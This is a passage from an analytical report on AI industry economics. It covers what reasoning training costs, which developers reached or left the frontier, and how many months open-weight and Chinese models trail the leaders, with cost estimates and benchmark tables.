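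| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, o1 scored 142.3 and R1 139.3, with overlapping margins of error.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts total training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. At the rate in the worked example, that would cost about $6 million for R1 and $64 million for o1. The o1 figure is speculative because it is based on the assumption that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute afterwards. If the figure is right, the tenfold difference comes almost entirely from the base models. R1's base model, V3, was seven months newer than GPT-4o. Epoch AI adds that many claims about how cheap R1 was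 are overstated.

The reasoning stage used very little compute. Even with every chip running at its full 16-bit speed, DeepSeek's 101,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero would give only 11% of the FLOP used to pretrain V3. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, the share would be between 0.5 and 2%. An earlier Epoch AI newsletter had estimated it at a fifth, which the chip-hours make very unlikely.

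Reasoning training was a good opportunity for newcomers because it greatly improved models with relatively little compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute for o1's reasoning training. This raised the score on PhD-level science questions from 48% to 77%, though o1 also used more compute for each answer. Using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference. The leaders had a large head start in pretraining, but they had barely begun reasoning training, which now mattered most.

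### Cheap copies and expensive base models

Other groups soon added reasoning to existing models for even less. In January 2025 NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Sky-T1* and said anyone could train a model like o1-preview for $450. The team collected solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and threw out the wrong ones. It then trained another Alibaba model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on the remaining 17,000 examples for 19 hours on eight H100s. The trained model solved 43% of the AIME 2024 math problems, compared with 17% before the training and 40% for o1-preview. On PhD-level science questions, it scored 57% and o1-preview scored 75%.

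In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. They gathered 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and of high quality. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which would cost $14 at $2 an hour.

They also made the model reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends its reasoning with the word "Wait", which often led it to identify a mistake. AIME accuracy rose from 27% to 50% with the training and to 57% with this trick added. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave 53% without the trick. The test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. The same Qwen model, before this training, scored 27% here but 17% when NovaSky tested it.

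Muennighoff and colleagues think that a model learns to reason during pretraining, from the many examples of reasoning in trillions of tokens of text, and that their 1,000 examples only bring that ability out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later account of the same work, likewise describes reasoning as latent in the pretrained model. On this view, the $14 paid for only the last step of a much more expensive process. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion parameters on that many tokens would take about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than V3's pretraining, and cost about $5.5 million. The copies also depended on Gemini and QwQ, which other companies had paid to develop.

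NovaSky's attempts with smaller Qwen models support this explanation. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly and often repeated themselves.

Reinforcement learning also depends on a good base model because the model has to get some answers right to learn. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. R1-Zero started with 15.6% accuracy on AIME. If every question were equally hard, a group of 16 answers would include at least one correct answer 93% of the time. For a model with 0.1% accuracy, that figure would be less than 2%, and most of the compute would be wasted.

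MiniMax published the most ambitious of these projects in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Its reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s for three weeks and cost $534,700. Most of the model's layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, and MiniMax calculated that M1 can therefore produce a very long answer with a quarter of the compute R1 would need. M1 solved 86% of AIME 2024 and 56% of the software problems, beating the original R1 on both. OpenAI's o3, released two months before M1, scored 92% and 69%.

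The $534,700 cost that MiniMax advertised covers only the last stage of training, reinforcement learning. Before that, the company pretrained its existing 456-billion-parameter model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. With 45.9 billion parameters active for each token, this extra pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would cost $3.3 million, six times as much as the reinforcement learning. The advertised cost is also less than 0.4% of the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in the year to September 2025.

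| Model | Base model | Added reasoning training | Cost of that training | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3 | reinforcement learning | $202,000 | 16%, 78% |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 examples | $450 | 17%, 43% |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 examples | $14 | 27%, 57% |
| MiniMax-M1 | MiniMax-Text-01 | reinforcement learning | $534,700 | not reported, 86% |

V3 and the Qwen models were open-weight, so a group could try reasoning training without paying for pretraining. But it had to use a base model someone else had released, and it could not surpass the leaders unless that model was as good as theirs.

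### Did reasoning training stay cheap?

Reasoning models did not make it cheaper for the leading firms to compete. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3, released in April 2025, as for o1, released four months earlier.

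If reasoning training starts at a tenth of pretraining compute, it matches it in about four to seven months at those rates. xAI said it had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025, seven months after o1. If half of Grok 4's FLOP went to reinforcement learning, that stage accounted for at least half of the model's estimated $490 million cost, because chips run less efficiently during it. That would be at least $245 million, over 800 times what DeepSeek spent on R1.

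The newcomers' use of compute for reinforcement learning grew much more slowly. MiniMax used 258,000 chip-hours for M1 in June 2025, less than twice the 142,000 that DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero and R1 in January. DeepSeek reported that post-training for V3.2, its December 2025 model, took more than a tenth as much compute as pretraining. That ratio was well above R1's but well below Grok 4's.

The tasks also became more expensive. A program can check the answer to a competition problem almost instantly, but checking a change to a large piece of software requires setting up the software and running its tests. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because each evaluation took so long. This explains why R1 scored only seven points higher than V3 on real software problems but 41 points higher on mathematics. MiniMax built isolated copies of real software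 projects to train M1 on, and got better results. Epoch AI thinks developers with little compute will still need to build such environments and do large-scale reinforcement learning themselves for their models to reason well on many kinds of tasks.

By the end of 2025 the leaders had moved ahead again. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. The 9-point gap was three times the gap between R1 and o1, partly because the best score was rising almost twice as fast as it had before April 2024, so a follower with the same delay now trailed by more points. The method had spread, however. Models from the Chinese companies Alibaba and Moonshot scored within a point of V3.2.

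There are no public figures on how much compute the leading models of 2026 used for reinforcement learning. Anthropic's limit of 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 models includes this stage, so the compute used for it cannot have grown tenfold every few months for long. Reinforcement learning could still have made those models more expensive than estimates based on FLOP alone. If half of a 10²⁶ FLOP run is reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the run costs about $360 million instead of $160 million.

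Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of a developer's compute, it can grow only as fast as their total compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can then do about a tenth as much reinforcement learning, the same disadvantage it already had in pretraining.

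## Which developers joined the frontier, and which dropped out?

The number of frontier developers grew, although forecasters had expected it to shrink. At the end of 2022, OpenAI had no close rival among public models. In early December 2026, three developers were within three months of the best public model and at least ten were within a year. By then, five well-funded start-ups had given up building frontier models, and four of them blamed the cost in one way or another.

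### Counting the frontier

People rarely say how close to the leader a developer has to be to count as a frontier developer. Even Epoch AI has no formal criteria for which companies its database treats as near the frontier. The counts below use the score of each developer's best public model. The developer's lag is the time between the first day any public model reached that score and the date of the census.

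*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far open-weight models trailed the frontier on December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

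| Date | Leader | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| End of 2024 | OpenAI | 1 or 2 | 3 | 5 to 16 |
| December 3, 2026 | Anthropic | 3 | 5 to 8 | at least 10 |

The counts include the leader. The 2022 counts are a judgement, because no shared test covers all the models of that time. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT. Google had trained PaLM, which had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. AI21 Labs and Cohere sold access to models of roughly GPT-3's quality. OpenAI had reached that level in 2020, so they were within a year of the leader only if their models were clearly better than GPT-3.

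OpenAI was still alone at the frontier a year later. In December 2023, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that no other lab had produced anything better than GPT-4, which was then nine months old. Vipra and Korinek's paper and Amodei's first cost forecasts date from 2023, when it was easy to imagine a frontier of very few firms.

Other organisations caught up with GPT-4 during 2024. *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) lists 18 organisations with models that ranked above the original GPT-4 by the end of the year on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The list overstates the number of frontier developers, because GPT-4 was 21 months old by then and two of the 18, Princeton and NexusFlow, had only tuned models that other organisations had pretrained.

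To be within twelve months of OpenAI at the end of 2024, a developer had to match GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Google, Anthropic and Meta did so easily. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came out 71 days after the first closed model to reach its score, which the date suggests was GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 came close, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 on a scale that SemiAnalysis built from four benchmarks. Only Google and Anthropic were within six months of OpenAI. DeepSeek would have joined them in a count taken three weeks later, after it released R1. No developer had clearly matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, by the end of the year, although Google had released a reasoning model twelve days earlier.

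In late 2026 the top three developers were very close. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, the best score was 58. Three weeks later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had about 62, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Both companies had passed the best score from October, so they were at most a few weeks behind Anthropic.

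Moonshot missed the three-month group by two days. It would have been in it a month earlier, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4. Amazon was just inside six months. Three others may belong there too:

- xAI, now called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.6 in August. The model scored 61, one point below Claude Fable 5, which had come out in June, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).
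- Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max had the best score in the same comparison on a test of banking tasks, narrowly ahead of Grok 4.6.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was level with Fable 5 at coding in early September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

DeepSeek and Z.ai are the last two of the ten. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored as well on a set of cybersecurity tests as closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash tied with GLM-5.3 on the Intelligence Index.

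The choice of test affects these counts a good deal. On the previous version of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. On the new version, which relies more on questions that developers cannot see in advance, the gap was 12 points. A count based only on the new version might put Moonshot further back.

In *The State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026), who invests in AI companies, calls the frontier "a three-lab race" between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. According to the report, Anthropic led on the Intelligence Index in October, while Google led in people's votes. On Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook OpenAI's o1 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 retook the lead sixteen days later. This is more competition than one would expect from a natural monopoly, which Vipra and Korinek thought the top of the market might be.

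Of the ten developers within a year of the leader in 2026, all but Moonshot were already on Willison's list at the end of 2024. So most of the growth in the six-month group came from developers that had been further behind.

### Who came in?

The table lists the main entrants since 2022. The figure for xAI is a running total over several rounds. The other figures each cover a single funding round or share sale, so those companies may have raised much more in total.

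| Developer | Start | Main backers and known funding | Source of chips | Recent model or series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | founded 2023 | Elon Musk and outside investors; over $30 billion by January 2026 | its own data centres | Grok 4.6 |
| DeepSeek | founded 2023 | the hedge fund High-Flyer | Nvidia chips, many of them High-Flyer's | V4.1 Flash |
| Moonshot | founded 2023 | Alibaba; over $1 billion in a 2024 round | little public information | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
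| Z.ai | founded 2019 | state funds, Alibaba, Tencent; about $560 million from its 2026 listing | rents, and owns some | GLM-5.3 |
| MiniMax | founded 2021 | Alibaba, Tencent; about $620 million from its 2026 listing | rents | M series |
| Alibaba | first Qwen model 2023 | its own business | its own cloud | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Xiaomi | first MiMo model 2025 | its own business | little public information | MiMo series |
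| StepFun | founded 2023 | Tencent and Shanghai state funds; about $700 million in January 2026 | little public information | Step series |
| Mistral | founded 2023 | the chip-equipment maker ASML; €1.7 billion in a 2025 round | rents, and is building its own | Mistral Large series |
| Meta | first LLaMA model 2023 | its own business | its own data centres, and rents some | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Amazon | first Nova model 2024 | its own business | its own cloud, including chips it designs | Ergo |

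Seven of the eleven developers are Chinese. TIME's 2024 list of organisations likely to survive rising costs included no Chinese companies. It did include Microsoft, which owns many chips but has no model of its own in any of the counts above.

Vipra and Korinek argued that a newcomer without customers could not earn back its training costs. Most of these entrants had funding to train models before they had customers for them. Alibaba, Xiaomi, Meta and Amazon could use profits from shopping, phones, advertising and cloud computing. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its trading business, and Musk could raise billions for xAI on his reputation. The start-ups that relied on ordinary investors had much less money. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent a little over $300 million in total, compared with $9.7 billion at Anthropic, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*.

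All the start-ups in the table date from 2023 or earlier, and the two later arrivals, Amazon and Xiaomi, are large companies. Start-ups founded after 2023 may be unable to reach the frontier, or they may need a few more years to build a strong model.

Well-funded developers also fell behind at times. Grok 4.3 scored 23 points lower than Grok 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so xAI had fallen well behind before it recovered. Meta made the leading open-weight models until 2025, then lost that position to Chinese developers and spent heavily to recover. By October 2026, its Muse Wonder Full model led one of the index's nine tests.

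### Who gave up?

In March 2024 Inflection, which had raised about $1.5 billion, announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Twelve days later Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff. Inflection presented the change as a move to customised models for businesses and did not blame the cost of computing.

Adept, which built AI agents for office software, had raised $415 million before Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues in June 2024. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money for its models.

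Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, lost its founders to Google that August, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. The company first said it could concentrate on its product because good models were now available from other developers. Its interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, later said that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very large start-up. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, two years after it stopped competing at the frontier. Futurism linked the bankruptcy to lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

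The German developer Aleph Alpha announced a $500 million funding package in late 2023. Less than a year later, it turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including those of other developers. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, said that merely having a European language model did not justify the investment.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee started 01.AI in Beijing in 2023. He said its October 2024 model, Yi-Lightning, cost only $3 million to train, and the company made Willison's list of developers that had beaten GPT-4. But in January 2025, 01.AI moved much of its pretraining team to a joint laboratory with Alibaba. Lee said only the largest companies could afford to keep building very large models.

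All five had raised more than the $78 million that GPT-4's final run would have cost at rental prices, so they could have paid for one such run. But they had no way to pay for a bigger one every year, plus the experiments, before their products earned much. This supports the fixed-cost argument more than the idea that a single run became too expensive. Character.AI's first explanation adds a cause that the cost forecasts left out, which is that a company had less reason to build its own model once good ones were cheap or free.

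Founders have reason to say that the market changed rather than that their model did not sell. Where their staff went is harder to dispute. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Alibaba, all large cloud companies, took on key staff from four of the five.

### Do the developers that remain depend on hyperscalers?

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to five million H100s and mostly in TPUs. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

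The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. One estimate cited by Epoch AI puts smuggling at over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips in 2024, far too few to close a gap of millions. All these shares are also based on the chips' rated speeds, which may differ from their actual speeds. This matters most for China, where Huawei's chips have overtaken Nvidia's as the main source of computing power, measured by rated speed.

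OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon built the largest data centre in Epoch AI's records for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, more than three times Anthropic's total expenses in 2025. Of the three developers at the top in late 2026, Google is a hyperscaler and the other two rent from hyperscalers, so this part of the prediction came true at the frontier.

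But neither company relies on a single supplier any more. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialised cloud company outside the big five, and signed agreements with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic expanded its contracts with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. A developer with four or five suppliers can more easily resist pressure from any one of them, even if it still depends on them as a group.

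xAI took another way out of dependence by building its own data centres in Memphis. It then had more computing power than it chose to use. The capacity that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic includes the whole of Colossus 1, which has the power of about 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists Google among SpaceX's customers as well, so even the largest owner of AI chips was renting more. Two of the three leaders were paying a competitor for computing, and the competitor's own models were behind theirs.

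Owning chips has not been enough to lead. Amazon's best model was 177 days behind the frontier set by Anthropic, which rented computing power from Amazon. Microsoft owned more chips than all Chinese companies combined but was not in the count.

The ties between cloud companies and developers extend to China. Alibaba, the country's largest cloud company, develops its own models and has invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Of the ten developers within a year of the leader, four (Google, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba) are hyperscalers. Among the other six, only SpaceXAI and DeepSeek clearly grew without a hyperscaler as investor or main supplier, though xAI used Oracle's cloud at least through 2024. Both companies had rich founders who could pay for chips themselves, an exception TIME's report had allowed for.

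### The crowd behind the leaders

There are far more developers of open-weight models than of leading closed ones. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, counted four substantial providers of closed models in February 2026 and described the open field as "brutally competitive". In a September 1 ranking in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

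Developers can release open-weight models without attracting many users or reaching the frontier. Most open-weight models never find many users, Lambert writes, because people try only the most successful ones and often keep a model once it works well enough. Lambert expected this to push many small and medium-sized developers into specialised niches or other lines of business. MiniMax, Xiaomi, StepFun and Mistral all publish open-weight models, but when Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, no open-weight model scored above 32, compared with 36 for Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5.

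Some open-weight models get a lot of use on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers can send requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there were open-weight, and seven of those came from China, according to Mozilla. That month DeepSeek overtook Google as the company with the most requests, a position Google had held for 51 weeks. OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the popularity of open models, because the service suits customers who compare prices and the figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly.

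China's leading AI companies earn much less than the use of their models suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the top six earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, a later piece in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, therefore treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more a matter of economics than of ability. Alibaba and Xiaomi can fund models from their other businesses for as long as they like. Like Inflection and Adept before them, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun need investors to keep funding them.

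So far the difference in resources has not reduced the number of developers following the frontier or left them further behind. Lambert had expected open models to lose ground because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had so much more money, computing power and user data. In February 2026 he still put the gap at about six months.

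## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

In 2026, estimates put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the leaders, with most between four and eight. Scharre had expected developers without access to the best chips to trail by two to three years. Anthropic predicted in a 2023 presentation that the leaders would pull away for good, but they have not done so when the gap is measured in months.

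Most of these estimates compare open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese by 2026, with closed models from the United States.

### How to calculate a lag

The counts of frontier developers above measured each lag from the day a leading model first reached a follower's score to the date of the count. Raschka also measured the lag to the day the follower's model came out. Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on September 1, 2026. The lag was therefore 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4 and 93 days on December 3, though neither score had changed. Moonshot had opened the model to users in October, and measuring to that date would give a lag of less than two months.

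A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases a better model. If a company releases a model every 100 days, and each one is 64 days behind the leaders when it comes out, the company is 164 days behind just before its next release and 114 days behind on average. An analyst who reports the lag on release day will therefore get a lower figure than one who averages over time, even if they agree on every model's score.

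Google also trailed and then caught up in 2026. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in early September, six months after OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reached that level in March. On October 13 Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166 and tied with Claude Fable 5.1, released six weeks earlier.

### What the measurements found

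In October 2025, Epoch AI looked at every ECI level that both open and closed models had reached since January 2023, and measured the time between the two types of model reaching it. Open models got there 3.5 months later on average, though the 90% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 5.3.

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged the leading model by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these recalculations. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright would raise the average lag to six months.

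The rule matters for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on April 20, 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5 in November 2025, so the lag was five months. But the margins of error run from 148 to 159 for Kimi and from 151 to 161 for Gemini. If the two models were really equal, the first closed model better than Kimi came out after Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag was shorter.

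Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The average lag for open models is shorter, partly because Meta, an American company, made the best ones for much of that time.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, found a longer lag. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind. As in the ECI, each model has an ability and each test a difficulty, but CAISI rates every task separately:

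chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025, while the newly released GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

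Several groups have measured the lag in hacking ability, because defenders can use that time to prepare. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the lag at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks and a seven-month-old one on longer simulated attacks.

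In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests to calculate that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months. The model scored 160, between March's GPT-5.4 (157) and April's GPT-5.5 (162). Barry measured the lag up to the date of the study, but GLM-5.3 was already in use in late August, four months after GPT-5.5, so its lag on release was shorter.

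Two other studies used different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists open models as seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Mozilla used data from METR, an evaluation group that estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. Length here means how long the task takes people. On that measure, open models were about 4.4 months behind.

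| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | open and closed models since 2023, ECI | 3.5 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open and closed models in 2026, ECI | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | open and closed models, length of tasks | 4.4 months |
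| Epoch AI | September 2026 | open and closed models, furniture photographs | 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release, 3 a month later |

### Why the measurements disagree

The largest disagreement concerns a single model. By DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was about as good as models that were two months old, while CAISI put the lag at eight months. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and these are some of the scores:

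| Test | Questions kept from developers? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | no | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | no | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | no | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | no | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | mostly | 46% | 63% | 79% |
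| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |

V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, only on the tests in the first three rows. On the other three, it was 14 to 17 points behind Opus 4.6 and more than 30 behind GPT-5.5.

The same pattern appears across many more tests. The lag here is the time between a closed model first passing a given score on a benchmark (5%, 10%, 15% and so on) and an open model passing the same score. In the first half of 2026, this lag was four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones.

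The most likely explanation is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests. They can train the models on similar questions, or fail to remove leaked test questions from the training data. Epoch AI gives this as a reason to think its four-month figure is too low.

Private tests also have problems, some of which exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server can lower a model's score. Some supposedly private questions have also reached the leading developers. OpenAI, for example, had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the best-known private benchmarks. The true lag in general ability is probably between the public and private figures, though it could be longer for everyday work, which resembles neither kind of test.

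Even without any tuning, a model can be close to the frontier at one thing and far behind at another. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 with a lag of 95 days by Raschka's count, and it scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on four tests of coding, research and office work that SemiAnalysis combined. But it scored 32% in a British and American test of hacking ability, on which the top US models averaged 76% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

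Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models once the best ones score close to 100%. A follower that scores 97% then looks almost level, even if the leaders would do much better on harder questions. The mathematics results in the table have reached that stage. An index that keeps such tests will show a shrinking gap, and one that replaces them with harder tests may show the gap suddenly widening.

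Estimates of the lag also rely on few models and incomplete results. When Epoch AI measured it in October 2025, too few results existed to score gpt-oss-120b or MiniMax's M2, so it warned that the current gap probably looked larger than it was.

### Has the lag become shorter since 2023?

Open models trail the leaders by less than they did when GPT-4 led. DeepSeek-V2 was the first open model to match GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about 14 months after GPT-4's release. The gap closed for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but OpenAI's first reasoning models reopened it that September.

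The trend after that depends on the index. SemiAnalysis found that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. It divided the years since 2022 into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and timed how long open models took to match the first leading model of each era. They took about a year and a half to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and five to six months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

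The first two figures are doubtful. SemiAnalysis dates the first open match for GPT-3.5 Turbo to July 2024, but on the ECI an open model had matched the much stronger GPT-4 two months earlier. SemiAnalysis also says an updated version of R1 caught up with o1-preview in May 2025, whereas Raschka says the original R1 did so in January, after 130 days. If the times for the first two eras were shorter, little of the halving would remain.

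The other measurements show no common trend. Raschka's figures for the lag on release day were 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On both public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI's measurements of the gap fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported in December that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published in November, matched a model from June on three new simulated networks.

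Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from 3.5 to four months, but that change is well within its margin of error. The safest reading is that the lag fell a good deal by mid-2024 and has since fluctuated without a clear trend. Even that is surprising, because the leaders spend much more on compute than the open developers do.

The leaders also release models more often than they used to. According to SemiAnalysis, the average time between major releases fell from 213 days in the first era to 51 in the third. At the new pace, a four-month lag is a little over two releases, while a fourteen-month lag was about two at the old pace. Someone who always uses the newest model might therefore feel that open models are as far behind as before.

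### Models that leaders have not released

A lag between public models leaves out the time a developer holds a finished model back. The lag in actual development is

development lag = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay runs from the end of training to release. SemiAnalysis puts the delay at 218 days for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 matched that model about 14 months after its release, and so about 21 months after OpenAI had finished training it, less whatever time DeepSeek spent on its own preparations.

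The delay between training a model and releasing it to the public can still be long. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software. The public got Claude Fable 5 in June. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis assumes, it took 114 days to reach the public. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 on Raschka's index 175 days after Fable 5's release. Amazon's development lag would then be about nine and a half months, minus the unknown time it held Ergo back.

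Holding a model back does not stop others from building something similar. In September 2026, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's open model could also build complete cyberattacks by itself. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's cyber scores of 160 for GLM-5.3 and 165 for Mythos Preview suggest that the comparison is only slightly generous to GLM-5.3.

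By November 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that scored 6.9 points higher than its best public one on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The best public score on Epoch AI's version rose from 159 in April to 169 in October, and at that rate 6.9 points is about four months of progress. If the two versions are comparable, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about seven months behind Anthropic's best model in early December, rather than three. Moonshot may also have had a better internal model, which would reduce the gap.

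SemiAnalysis notes that such delays are not new, so they cannot explain why the public lag is shorter than it was in the GPT-4 era. The delays could still make a short public lag misleading in a given month.

### Long tasks and growing gaps

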